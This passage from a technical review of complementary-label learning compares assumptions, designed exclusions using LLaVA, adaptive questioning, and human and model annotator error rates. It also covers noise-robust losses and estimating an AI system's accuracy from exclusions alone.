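*Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* replaces the matrix with a simpler assumption, called "selected completely at random". Every item outside class k receives the label "not k" with the same probability c(k), whatever its true class and appearance. c(k) can differ between classes, so annotators may say "not cardiovascular" more often than "not digestive". The assumption suits projects that ask yes/no questions about one class at a time.

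Under this assumption, the records labelled "not neurological" are a fair sample of all non-neurological records. If a quarter of all records are neurological, their contribution to the risk is the average loss for the answer "neurological" over all records, minus 0.75 times its average over the records labelled "not neurological". The sum of these differences over all classes is the whole risk (own rearrangement of the published formula).

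The method therefore needs the proportion of each class, but no items with known classes. If the proportions are unknown, a project can estimate them from the exclusions by also assuming, roughly, that the items of one class do not look like a blend containing items of another. When the researchers introduced errors into the proportions, small errors had little effect on accuracy, but large ones reduced it.

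With 20 classes and three human exclusions per image, the method reached 20.1%, while none of nine rivals exceeded 8.1%. With ten classes, it led the best rival by less than one point using one network and by 4.5 points using another.

Under the assumption, some classes can be ruled out more often than others, but this unevenness can't carry information about the right class. The hospital's table violates the assumption because doctors say "not digestive" about 80% of neurological records but 10% of respiratory ones. The assumption also doesn't help a hospital that consults only the cardiologist. If no records are labelled "not neurological", the average that the formula subtracts can't be computed.

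### Creating a pattern on purpose

In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues create a strong pattern without looking up the true classes. They use an encoder, a network trained without labels to turn images into lists of numbers. A clustering algorithm then uses these numbers to sort the training images into as many clusters as there are classes. For each cluster, they draw four class names at random.

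LLaVA-v1.6, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, then acts as the annotator. It receives each image with the four class names from its cluster, in shuffled order, and picks one that does not fit the image. Finally, forward correction trains a classifier on these exclusions, using a matrix estimated from five true labels per class.

Suppose most photographs of otters fall in a cluster where each photograph is labelled "not bus", "not rose", "not lamp" or "not cloud", and few other classes receive the same mixture of labels. The learner can infer little about otters from "not bus" alone, but the label is still informative because the otters share it.

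The next table gives the accuracy of forward correction for several kinds of exclusion. "Random options" means that the annotator chose among four classes drawn afresh for each image. In the last column, LLaVA named the class of each training image and a classifier learned from those names by ordinary training:

| Data set | Uniform, error-free | Humans, random options | LLaVA, random options | LLaVA, options shared by cluster | LLaVA names the class |
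|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 39.3% | 56.6% | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-20 | 20.5% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 50.8% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.5% | – | – | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.0% | – | – | 32.2% | 16.5% |

Sharing the options within clusters raised accuracy by about 25 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20, with the same annotator and number of options. Three or four options worked best, and accuracy fell steadily as more were added.

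PRODEN and the method with one constant per class, which both ignore the pattern, reached only 1.0% accuracy on the same CIFAR-100 exclusions, the same as random guessing. PRODEN treats the 99 remaining classes as equally compatible with the label, although the pattern singles out a few of them.

### Where the extra information comes from

Mai and colleagues explain the gain by the information that each exclusion carries about the true class. They measured it by counting how often each exclusion occurred for each class. The exact values for uniform exclusions are added here (own calculation):

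| Bits per exclusion | Uniform, exact | Uniform, measured | Humans, random options | LLaVA, random options | LLaVA, shared options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.152 | 0.153 | 0.081 | 0.303 | 1.122 |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.074 | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.122 | 0.704 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.014 | 0.180 | – | – | 2.071 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.007 | 0.362 | – | – | 1.805 |

Human exclusions carry less than uniform ones because some of them wrongly rule out the true class.

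For 100 and 200 classes, the measured uniform values are about 12 and 50 times the exact ones, probably because of small-sample bias. On CIFAR-100, 50,000 exclusions are spread over 9,900 combinations of true and excluded class, or about five per combination, and chance differences between such small counts look like a pattern. The standard approximation for this bias predicts measured values of 0.153, 0.079, 0.15 and 0.29 bits for the four data sets (own calculation). These predictions match the first two measured values almost exactly and account for most of the excess in the other two. A bias of this size is too small to explain the 2.071 and 1.805 bits of the designed exclusions.

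Part of that information comes from the clusters rather than the annotator. When Mai and colleagues changed only the encoder on CIFAR-10, the information per exclusion fell from 1.28 bits to about 0.4, and accuracy fell too. The comparison's figures are not fully consistent. For ten equally common classes, the information gained and the uncertainty left should add up to 3.32 bits, but for the best encoder they add up to 2.85. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between the encoders.

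In another experiment, they assigned four wrong options to each true class of CIFAR-20 and compared LLaVA's choices with random picks from the same four. Forward correction reached 68.9% with LLaVA and 69.8% with the random picks, so LLaVA's view of the image added nothing once the options excluded the true class. With clusters, the options can include the true class, but an annotator that picked one of 100 classes at random, without looking at the image, would still be right in 99% of its exclusions (own calculation). Everything the learner gained would then come from the clusters. Random picks from each cluster's options would be a useful control for the main experiment.

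The annotator's habits can still strengthen the pattern. Mai and colleagues changed the prompt so that LLaVA answered with an option's number instead of its name. On CIFAR-100, the information fell from 2.07 to 1.06 bits and accuracy dropped by 8 points. If LLaVA tends to pick the same one of a cluster's four options, the cluster is easier to recognise from the exclusions, even if that choice is unrelated to the image.

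The main result for CIFAR-100 is also unusually high. Only the original combination of annotator model, prompt and cluster number exceeded 40%. Other models gave 36.2% to 39.1%, and larger numbers of clusters gave 34.2% to 37.0%. The high result may be partly due to a lucky draw of options, which repeated training on the same labels would not reveal. Results on the other data sets varied much less.

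A further comparison casts doubt on bits as the explanation. Mai and colleagues trained a classifier on uniform exclusions and used the five true labels per class directly as training examples, not just to estimate the matrix. It reached 44.5% on CIFAR-100. They compare this with the 46.7% from designed exclusions, which used a larger network. With the same network, ResNet-18, designed exclusions gave 44.8%, a lead of only 0.3 points. The lead was 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 1.7 on CIFAR-20 and 4.0 on Tiny ImageNet.

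Added together, the uniform exclusions and the 500 true labels on CIFAR-100 carry about 4,000 bits, while the designed exclusions carry over 100,000 (own calculation). If bits per label determined accuracy, the results would be far apart. The rise in accuracy from 5.5% to 44.5% with 500 labelled images is also surprising, so the experiment should be repeated independently. If the result holds up, better use of the true labels that the method already requires can provide much of the benefit of designed exclusions.

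The paper's theorem also leaves this question open. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the error rate that depends on H(Y) − I(Y; X), the uncertainty about the class that remains after seeing the image. This bound is the same for every kind of exclusion. The proof then replaces H(Y) with the smaller quantity H(Y | Ȳ), the uncertainty about the class after seeing the exclusion. More informative exclusions make the new bound weaker, but the original bound still applies, so the weaker bound is not evidence that these exclusions produce a better classifier.

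Limiting the options to four does not guarantee informative exclusions. In a ten-class counterexample from Mai and colleagues, a dense matrix leaves 1.20 bits of uncertainty, while a version with four options per class leaves 3.05 bits. To be informative, exclusions need to differ between true classes, but in the counterexample the classes share most of them.

### Is excluding a class easier than naming it?

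With LLaVA as the annotator, designed exclusions did better than naming the class on three of the four data sets and worse on CIFAR-10. Mai and colleagues conclude that for tasks with many classes, a vision-language model may be more reliable at determining what an image is not than what it is. The comparison supports a narrower claim, because the two pipelines differ in more than the question put to LLaVA.

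The exclusion pipeline also received the clusters and five true labels per class (1,000 labels for Tiny ImageNet), which the naming pipeline did not. Those labels could have been used to estimate how often LLaVA confuses one class with another, and forward correction could then have allowed for those errors too. The prompts also differed. LLaVA chose from four classes when excluding but from the full list of up to 200 when naming, where it often answered that an image was too blurry until the researchers forced a choice.

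On CIFAR-20, the class names seem to be part of the problem, with examples such as "large omnivores and herbivores" and "non-insect invertebrates". Naming led to 33.2% accuracy there but 36.5% on CIFAR-100, which contains the same images sorted into finer classes. Since every fine class belongs to one broad class, the CIFAR-100 classifier would identify the broad class at least 36.5% of the time (own calculation). Asking for the fine class, such as "otter", and looking up its broad class would therefore have worked better than asking for the broad class directly.

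On CIFAR-100, excluding has almost no advantage if the 46.7% is an outlier, because the variants with other models, prompts and numbers of clusters scored between about 34% and 39%. On Tiny ImageNet, most variants scored above 30%, well above the 16.5% for naming. The comparison covers only LLaVA, and a stronger model might name far more classes correctly.

### Letting the learner choose the question

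A learner can use its current predictions to decide what to ask next, whereas clusters fix the options before training starts. In *Active Learning with Partial Feedback* (Hu, Lipton and colleagues, 2018), the learner chooses both an image and a yes/no question about a single class or a group of classes, such as "is it a dog?". The groups come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Each answer shortens the list of possible classes for that image, and the learner can ask about the same image again or move on to another.

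The experiments tested three rules for choosing questions. The first picks the question with the highest expected information, which is the one whose probability of a "yes" answer is closest to one half. The second minimises the expected number of candidates left, and the third maximises the expected number eliminated.

For the patient record with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, all three rules select the question "is it neurological?". Its answer carries 0.97 bits, against 0.47 for "is it cardiovascular?", and leaves 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 candidates on average, so it eliminates 2.2 of the four (own calculation). The rules differ in which record they select. Minimising the number of remaining candidates favours a record with two left, because one more question settles it, whereas maximising the number eliminated favours an untouched record, because a record with two candidates can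 lose only one.

On Tiny ImageNet, labelling all 100,000 images took 827,000 questions with a fixed strategy of splitting the classes and 484,000 with the third rule. That is 4.8 questions per image, fewer than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 equally likely classes, because the model's predictions had already made some classes more likely (own calculation). The second rule gave the most accurate classifiers. After 250,000 questions, its accuracy was 8.1 percentage points, or 26%, higher than the fixed strategy's, which implies an accuracy of about 39% for the second rule (own calculation).

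Most active learning methods concentrate on images that are hard for the model to classify. In these experiments, choosing the questions helped a great deal even when the images were random, while choosing uncertain images without also choosing the questions did no better than using random images. Hu and colleagues point out that the model may learn less from easy images, but that these also take fewer questions to label.

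Adaptive questions do not require a transition matrix. The learner picks each question from the image and the earlier answers, without knowing the true class. If the answers are correct, every class left on the shortlist would have led to the same questions and answers, so the shortlist is proper in the sense of the previous section (own derivation). Hu and colleagues can therefore train on the negative logarithm of the shortlisted classes' total probability. They simulated all the answers from true labels, though, and a single wrong "no" would permanently remove the correct class. They also began with exact labels for 5% of the images, or 25 per class on Tiny ImageNet.

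The unbiased formula for random groups of classes is less flexible because it relies on questions drawn independently of the item. Su and colleagues leave adaptive, non-uniform and noisy questions to future work.

One question can also cover several items. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning* (2025) lets the learner ask for an item's class, whether all items in a group belong to class c, or whether any of them do. A "no" to the last question rules out class c for the whole group. With 100 equally common classes and ten random images, the answer is "no" 90% of the time. An answer provides 0.46 bits of information on average, compared with 0.08 for a question about one image (own calculation). But the annotator has to inspect ten images, so the time saved depends on how quickly they can do that.

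In practice, the annotator's knowledge limits the choice of questions. Hu and colleagues note that "is this an animal?" is easy to answer, while a question about 500 unrelated classes would be as hard as naming the right class. Sometimes the available tests also limit the choice. Hutton and colleagues give the example of a doctor who treats an infection with a drug that works against certain bacteria. If the treatment succeeds exactly when the responsible bacterium is one of them, the outcome shows whether the bacterium belongs to that group. The doctor can only test groups for which a drug exists.

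## How reliably do people and models rule classes out?

When ruling out classes for everyday photographs, crowdworkers are wrong in about 3 to 5% of their answers and vision-language models in less than 1%. Even a few percent matters, because a wrong exclusion trains the classifier to avoid the right class, whereas a correct exclusion removes only one of many wrong classes.

### Crowdworkers ruling out one class

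The best evidence on human exclusions comes from the CLImage data sets. Wang and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid three cents for every ten images. Three workers ruled out a class for each image, each choosing from a fresh draw of four random classes. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-20 and two small subsets of Tiny ImageNet. Their true classes were already known, so the researchers could count the mistakes. The third column and the Tiny ImageNet figures in the last column are own calculations:

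| Data set | Wrong exclusions | Wrong when the true class was an option | Fewer errors than random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.93% | 9.8% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-20 | 2.80% | 14.0% | 44.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 classes | 5.19% | 13.0% | 48.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes | 3.21% | 16.1% | 35.8% |

With ten classes, the true class is among the four options 40% of the time, and workers can only make a mistake when it is. An overall error rate of 3.93% therefore means that they were wrong in 9.8% of those cases, whereas random picks would be wrong in 25%. With 20 classes, the true class is among the options only 20% of the time, so the overall error rate is lower even though workers did worse when the true class was included.

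These errors may have little to do with knowledge, since most people can recognise a cat or a truck. The error rate on CIFAR-10 could arise if 39% of the answers were random clicks and the rest were correct, or if workers misread the question about 10% of the time and picked the class that fitted the image (own calculation).

Wang and colleagues compared workers who excluded a class for CIFAR images with others who had named the class. On CIFAR-10, the workers who named classes made 80% fewer errors than random answers would, and those who excluded one made 60.7% fewer. With 20 classes, the reductions were 73% and 44%. Naming still had the higher error rate, about 18% on CIFAR-10, because a random name is wrong 90% of the time. But if those errors are spread evenly across the other classes, a name carries about 2.1 bits, roughly 25 times the 0.081 bits measured for a human exclusion (own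 calculation).

The workers also ruled out dissimilar and familiar classes more often, as Yu and colleagues had predicted. They tended to rule out animals for a photograph of a vehicle. On Tiny ImageNet they chose "pizza" and "torch" much more often than "cardigan" or "alp", and on CIFAR-20 they favoured short, concrete names such as "fish" and "people".

### Why a small error rate matters

Suppose annotators rule out the true class at a rate η and otherwise choose uniformly among the wrong classes. If a class has probability p of being correct, the probability that they rule it out is

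q = (1 − η)/(K − 1) − p·(1 − Kη)/(K − 1)

Without errors, q is (1 − p)/(K − 1), so errors multiply the effect of p on q by 1 − Kη (own derivation, equivalent to a formula in *CAVA*). A learner relies on this effect to tell likely classes from unlikely ones. At η = 1/K the effect vanishes, because annotators rule out every class equally often whatever the image shows. When η is above 1/K, they rule out the correct class more often than any other.

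| Wrong exclusions (η) | Signal left, K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Reversed |

Random picks are wrong at a rate of 1/K, so the share of the signal left equals the percentage reduction in errors compared with random picks. The CIFAR-10 workers made 60.7% fewer errors, so 60.7% of the signal remains. The number of labels needed to detect a given difference between classes grows with the inverse square of this share, so human error rates would multiply that number by about 2.7 on CIFAR-10, 5.2 on CIFAR-20, 4.3 on the ten Tiny ImageNet classes and 7.8 on the 20 (own calculation). With ten classes, an error rate of 3.93% reduces the information in a uniform exclusion by three quarters, from 0.152 to 0.037 bits.

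*CAVA* tested how wrong exclusions affect accuracy by adding them to CIFAR-10 at known rates and training classifiers with the surrogate loss −ln(1 − p). Accuracy was 68.5% with 2% of the exclusions wrong, 38.7% with 5%, and 7.9% with 10%, the rate at which the labels carry no information. With 25% wrong, accuracy was 1.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the classifier had learned to avoid the correct class.

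Error rates from different questions are hard to compare. When annotators pick one of four random classes to rule out, the true class is among the four with probability 4/K, where K is the number of classes. If they wrongly rule it out in a fraction e of those cases, the overall error rate η is 4e/K, and the remaining signal is 1 − 4e regardless of K. A very low η with 100 classes may therefore mean only that the annotator rarely had a chance to make a mistake.

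Mistakes remove less of the signal when annotators are asked "is it class k?". Suppose they wrongly say "no" to the true class 10% of the time and never wrongly say "yes". With ten classes, the "no" answers keep 89% of their signal, compared with 60% when annotators choose from four options at the same error rate (own calculation). However, annotators may not make mistakes equally often on the two kinds of question.

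### Training on human exclusions

Wang and colleagues trained the same network on error-free uniform exclusions and on one human exclusion per image. Forward correction had these test accuracies:

| Data set | Uniform, error-free | Human, uniform matrix | Human, actual matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.2% | 34.8% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-20 | 21.5% | 8.0% | 20.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 classes | 36.3% | 23.9% | 30.2% |
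| Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes | 12.6% | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Training on ordinary labels gave 82.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 63.8% on CIFAR-20. Ye, Mai and colleagues (2024), in their paper on *libcll*, a software toolkit for complementary labels, found a similar drop with a larger network. With the loss −ln(1 − p), its accuracy fell from 65.5% when trained on error-free CIFAR-10 exclusions to 36.2% when trained on human ones.

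To find the cause, Wang and colleagues removed the wrong exclusions from the human data a quarter at a time. Accuracy rose with each step and approached the accuracy reached with error-free uniform exclusions. They then added errors at the same rates to uniform exclusions, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell along almost the same curve. They concluded that errors explain most of the gap. The skew in the workers' choices mainly made forward correction overfit, so its accuracy fell further from its peak by the end of training.

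With 20 classes, errors seem to be only part of the problem. *CAVA* removed 98% of the wrong exclusions from the CIFAR-20 data, yet accuracy with −ln(1 − p), a loss that assumes uniform exclusions, rose only from 7.7% to 10.8%. Forward correction had already reached 20.3% with all the errors included, because it used the actual transition matrix. Allowing for the skew therefore helped more than removing the errors. The comparison is imperfect because the *CAVA* accuracies come from the end of training, while those of Wang and colleagues come from the best epoch on a validation set.

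Using all three workers' exclusions for each image raised accuracy but did not close the gap. The peak accuracy of forward correction with the actual matrix rose from 38.9% to 49.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.3% to 24.2% on CIFAR-20. If errors only weakened the signal, tripling the labels should have roughly offset the factor of 2.7 on CIFAR-10. Part of the shortfall may arise because three labels for one image provide less information than labels for three different images. Networks also memorise individual wrong exclusions, an effect this calculation leaves out. By the end of training, accuracy with three labels per CIFAR-10 image had dropped to 37.8%.

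All of these results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used ordinary labels to choose the learning rate and the stopping point. When they chose the learning rate using only human exclusions, most methods lost between 0.5 and 5 percentage points of accuracy. Forward correction lost more on error-free CIFAR-10 exclusions, falling from 64.2% to 53.4%.

### Human shortlists

For the PLENCH benchmark, Wang and colleagues collected shortlists instead of single exclusions. Ten workers looked at each CIFAR-10 training image and selected every class that might be right, up to a limit. The 502,190 lists contain 712,109 classes, or 1.4 per list, so at least 58% of the lists name only one class (own calculation).

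The next table compares the benchmark's two versions of these lists. The last column divides the share of lists that miss the true class by the average number of excluded classes (own calculation):

| Version | Classes left on average | Lists without the true class | Errors per excluded class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest single list | 3.49 | 17.56% | 2.7% |
| All ten lists combined | 4.87 | 0.13% | 0.03% |

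The longest lists are slightly more reliable per excluded class than the single exclusions in CLImage. But each list excludes six or seven classes, and one mistake rules out the right class. These lists may not represent a typical worker, because the person who ticks the most boxes for an image may be unusually careful or careless.

Combining the lists excludes a class only if all ten workers left it out. This adds 1.4 candidates per image but loses the true class for only about 65 of the 50,000 images. PRODEN also produced better classifiers from these longer, more accurate lists. A project can combine lists this way without knowing any true classes, although it must pay for ten annotations per image.

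The remaining errors suggest that workers tend to fail on the same images. All ten workers' lists missed the true class in 0.13% of cases. If their mistakes were independent, each list would have to miss it about half the time to produce that rate (own calculation), which is far above the 18% error rate of workers who named a single class. Adding annotators therefore removes careless mistakes better than mistakes caused by a misleading image.

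### Vision-language models

When the vision-language model LLaVA chose among four random classes for CIFAR-10 images, only 0.24% of its exclusions were wrong, according to *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*. Error rates stayed low when images in the same cluster shared their four options. They also changed with the prompt:

| Data set | Random picks | LLaVA answers with the class name | LLaVA answers with the option's number |
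|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.23% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-20 | 5% | 0.80% | 1.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.026% | 0.014% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 0.006% | 0.036% |

The rates for 100 and 200 classes come from very few mistakes: 13 and 7 wrong exclusions among 50,000 on CIFAR-100, and 6 and 36 among 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet (own calculation). With the class-name prompt, LLaVA made 84% fewer errors than random picks on CIFAR-20 and at least 97% fewer on the other three data sets. Crowdworkers made 44% fewer errors than random picks on CIFAR-20 and 60.7% fewer on CIFAR-10.

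Such models are right much less often when they name the class. In *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two models name the class of each CIFAR-100 training image. CLIP, which matches images to text, was right for 75.7% of them, and Qwen2.5-VL for 45.8%. They made 75% and 45% fewer errors than random naming would, while LLaVA made 97% fewer errors than random exclusion would (own calculation). Relative to chance, these models look better at excluding classes than at naming them, the reverse of the result for crowdworkers. The comparison is rough because the naming and exclusion results come from different models.

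An annotator who may rule out any wrong class can avoid the difficult decisions. For example, LLaVA can label a photograph of an otter "not bus" without distinguishing otters from beavers. That keeps its error rate low, but the exclusions give little direct information about the classes that are hardest to tell apart.

Accuracy on everyday photographs may not carry over to specialised images. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of ten types of land, CLIP named the right class for 43.2% of images and Qwen2.5-VL for 39.4%. Even when the two models agreed, they were wrong 18% of the time, compared with 7% on CIFAR-100. Models that confuse these classes would probably also rule out the right class more often, at least when the options are similar.

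### Losses that tolerate wrong exclusions

Few methods allow for wrong exclusions. Ye and colleagues list twelve methods for complementary labels and the assumptions behind each, and only one was designed for such errors. Ishiguro, Ishida and Sugiyama (2022) presented it in *Learning from Noisy Complementary Labels with Robust Loss Functions*, where they derived conditions on the loss under which errors do not affect what the algorithm learns.

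The unbiased risk estimator shows why the choice of loss matters. If a share η of otherwise uniform exclusions is wrong, its average for an item of true class y is

η·(L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K)) + (1 − Kη)·L(y)

where L(k) is the loss if class k were correct (own derivation). With cross-entropy, the sum in the first term grows when the model confidently prefers one class, so errors push the model towards undecided answers. With a symmetric loss, such as the mean absolute error 2 − 2p, the sum is the same for every prediction. Only the second term then matters, and for η below 1/K it is the true loss on a smaller scale. With enough data, the best classifier is therefore the same as without errors.

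The guarantee for the mean absolute error has helped with artificial errors but not with human ones. Wang and colleagues added random errors to uniform CIFAR-10 exclusions, aiming to match the human error rate. Training with the mean absolute error then gave 41.3% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for forward correction. On the human exclusions, it gave about 18%, compared with about 35% for forward correction.

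Wang and colleagues infer that human errors differ fundamentally from artificial ones, but the skew in the human labels could also explain the results. The robust losses and one version of gradient ascent used the actual transition matrix. Gradient ascent reached 30.2% accuracy with that matrix and 34.7% with the uniform one. Both methods invert the matrix, which can magnify random variation when the labels are skewed. An experiment with skewed exclusions and artificial errors could distinguish between the two explanations.

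### Finding wrong exclusions and using them as ordinary labels

A project can look for errors instead of tolerating them. *CAVA*, published in October 2026, does this with a small set of images whose true classes are known (2,000 in most of the experiments). A fixed network turns all the images into lists of numbers, which the method uses to compare each training image with the known ones and estimate which class it most resembles. If the annotator ruled out that class, the method flags the exclusion as wrong.

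A flagged label can still be useful. If an annotator says "not cardiovascular" about a record that clearly describes heart failure, the exclusion is false but names the correct field. Training can either drop the flagged label or use "cardiovascular" as an ordinary label.

Reusing flagged labels is safe only if most of them really are errors. Assume that the comparison with the known images picks the wrong class at a rate e, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's. The share of flagged exclusions that are truly wrong is then

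η(1 − e) / (η(1 − e) + (1 − η)·e/(K − 1))

With ten classes and an e of 10%, the share of flags that are correct is 77% at the crowdworkers' error rate of 3.93%, but only 16% at LLaVA's error rate of 0.24% (own calculation). When the annotator is this accurate, most flags are false alarms, and reusing them would add more wrong labels than right ones.

On the four CLImage data sets, the method led to large gains for classifiers trained with −ln(1 − p):

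| Data set | All exclusions | Flagged labels removed | Flagged labels reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.4% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-20 | 7.7% | 10.3% | 48.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 classes | 14.9% | 27.4% | 52.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes | 4.6% | 9.6% | 36.1% |

Removing errors accounts for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10, while nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-20 comes from the reused labels. The human data for CIFAR-20 contain about 1,160 errors, so finding them all would add about 58 ordinary labels per class (own calculation). Even so few ordinary labels can help far more than a cleaner set of exclusions.

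The table overstates the accuracy a real project could expect. The network that turned the images into numerical features had been trained on the true labels of all the training images, and a project with those labels would not need exclusions. The researchers also tested features from CLIP, which was not trained on those labels. With a quarter of the exclusions wrong, switching to CLIP features lowered accuracy after reusing flagged labels from 91.6% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.3% to 67.4% on CIFAR-20. The 25% error rate also favours this approach, because 12,500 of the 50,000 "exclusions" name the correct class.

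Training a network from scratch on only the 2,000 known images gave 71.5% and 43.1%, well below both sets of results. A simple classifier using CLIP features and those 2,000 labels would be a fairer comparison. The researchers found that a classifier fitted to the known images detects wrong exclusions as well as their method does. Such a classifier may also be accurate enough to label many of the training images directly.

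More generally, the paper shows that existing tools for finding bad labels can fail on exclusions. These tools often treat all items labelled "cat" as examples of cats, but images labelled "not cat" mostly show something else. A direct adaptation of one earlier method works when the error rate η is above 1/K, cannot detect errors when η equals 1/K, and ranks wrong exclusions as the most trustworthy when η is below 1/K, as it is for people. When this method flagged 3% of the CIFAR-20 exclusions, only 9.9% of those were wrong, compared with 75.9% for *CAVA*.

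### From crowdworkers to experts

Workers in the CLImage project had to rule out a class even when they were unsure. Elimination testing, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs and colleagues proposed for multiple-choice exams in 1956, lets test-takers show how much they know by crossing out every option they believe is wrong. On a question with K options, they gain one point for each wrong option they cross out and lose K − 1 points if they cross out the right answer. With four options, someone who correctly eliminates two earns 2 points, while someone who knows the answer can earn 3.

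Crossing out an option that has probability p of being right earns 1 − Kp points on average (own derivation). This has the same form as the signal left in an exclusion with error rate η. Crossing out an option therefore gains points on average only if the option is less likely to be right than a random guess, which is also the condition for exclusions to be informative. A labelling project could pay annotators this way, but only for items with known answers.

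The CLImage crowdworkers earned a fraction of a cent per image for labelling easy photographs, and most could probably have named the right class. A cardiologist knows more and has more reason to be careful, but also sees patients whose symptoms do not point clearly to the heart. The error rate for experts judging hard cases could be lower or higher than 4%, and none of these studies measured it.

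The hospital example shows how much error might be acceptable. Suppose the hospital picks one of the four specialists at random for each record, and each specialist misses a fifth of the cases in their own field but never claims a case from another field. Then 6.25% of the exclusions are wrong. With only four fields, 75% of the signal remains (own calculation), more than in the CIFAR-10 data.

This calculation treats the mistakes as random. If specialists all overlook the same kind of case, such as heart attacks without chest pain, similar records will all be labeled "not cardiovascular". A classifier will then learn to rule out heart problems in these patients, and more exclusions from other cardiologists will reinforce the mistake. Comparing the records with a set of known diagnoses can reveal the mistake only if someone has correctly identified such cases before.

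## Can an AI system be graded when nobody can name the right answer?

On multiple-choice questions, exclusions are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right, even if nobody knows the answer to any of the questions. The estimate takes many more labels than ordinary grading, and a few wrong exclusions can shift it by tens of percentage points.

Graders normally compare a system's answers with an answer key, but reliable keys are hard to write for difficult questions. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on theoretical physics problems, initially marked several answers from the model Astra as wrong. Checks with the experts revealed subtle errors in the original solutions and showed that Astra's answers were correct. Physicists could settle those cases, but Yin and colleagues are concerned with questions that span too many fields for any one expert to settle.

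### One random specialist per question

The protocol assigns one specialist to each class. For every patient record, the hospital picks one of its four specialists at random and asks them whether the illness belongs to their field. The AI system then names a field for the same record.

This is the random "is it class k?" question again, so if the answers are correct, a "no" is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong classes. The records with a "yes" and those with a "no" are also both representative samples, so the method works even if some fields are much more common than others.

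Let A be the system's accuracy and q the share of ruled-out answers that it avoided. A system that is right always avoids the ruled-out answer. A system that is wrong has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong classes, and the exclusion names that same class with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

q = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If a system avoids the ruled-out field for 90% of the records, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The 90% alone is misleading because random guessing would avoid the ruled-out field 75% of the time with four fields and 94% of the time with 16 (own calculation). Yin and colleagues note that their formula is the 2019 risk estimator of Ishida and colleagues applied to the zero-one loss.

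The formula is right on average, but a single estimate can be an impossible value. With 16 fields, a system that happens to avoid 92% of the exclusions has an estimated accuracy of −20% (own calculation).

### How many exclusions replace one ordinary label

The formula multiplies every random fluctuation in q by K − 1. With n exclusions, the variance of the estimate is

(K − 1)²·q(1 − q)/n = (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n

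With n ordinary labels, it is A(1 − A)/n. Dividing one by the other shows that matching the precision of one ordinary label takes

1 + (K − 2)/A

exclusions. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 labels of each kind (own calculation):

| Classes (K) | Accuracy (A) | Exclusions per ordinary label | Standard error, ordinary labels | Standard error, exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 3.5 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
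| 10 | 80% | 11 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 16 | 80% | 18.5 | 1.3 points | 5.4 points |
| 16 | 20% | 71 | 1.3 points | 10.7 points |

The ratio falls towards K − 1 as the system approaches perfect accuracy, so exclusions are most efficient for strong systems and least efficient for a weak system on a task with many fields.

Yin and colleagues also prove bounds that hold for any sample size. The simplest guarantees an estimate within 5 points of the true accuracy, with 95% probability, after about 740 ordinary labels or (K − 1)² times as many exclusions. That is about 6,600 exclusions for four classes and 166,000 for 16. The bound is conservative because it holds for every possible accuracy. For a system with 20% accuracy on 16 classes, the usual normal approximation gives about 17,500 exclusions (own calculation). Their second bound uses the observed variance and is usually tighter when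 the system rarely picks an excluded class.

Specialists who cover several fields can rule out more at once. Accuracy can also be estimated from the question that Su and colleagues study, whether the true class is in a random group of m classes. After a "no", the system's error rate is (K − 1)/m times the share of its answers that fall inside the ruled-out group. With 16 fields, 20% accuracy and groups of four, it takes about 15 specialist answers to replace an ordinary label, compared with 71 for single fields (own derivation). The groups have to be random, as in Su and colleagues' simulations, but a real specialist usually covers related fields. If one doctor always answers for both heart and lung disease, a "no" can never reveal that the system confuses the two.

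A hospital that wants to grade only one system can do so more efficiently by sending each record to the specialist in the field the system chose. If the system answers "cardiovascular", the cardiologist's "yes" or "no" shows whether it is right. For this purpose, each reply is as good as an ordinary label, however many fields there are (own reasoning). The drawback is that the choice of specialist depends on that one system's answers. If the hospital chooses specialists at random instead, it can reuse their replies to grade any number of systems, including later ones.

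### Combining "yes" and "no" answers

The random protocol produces both kinds of label, and each kind gives its own estimate of accuracy. Yin and colleagues describe two ways to combine the estimates.

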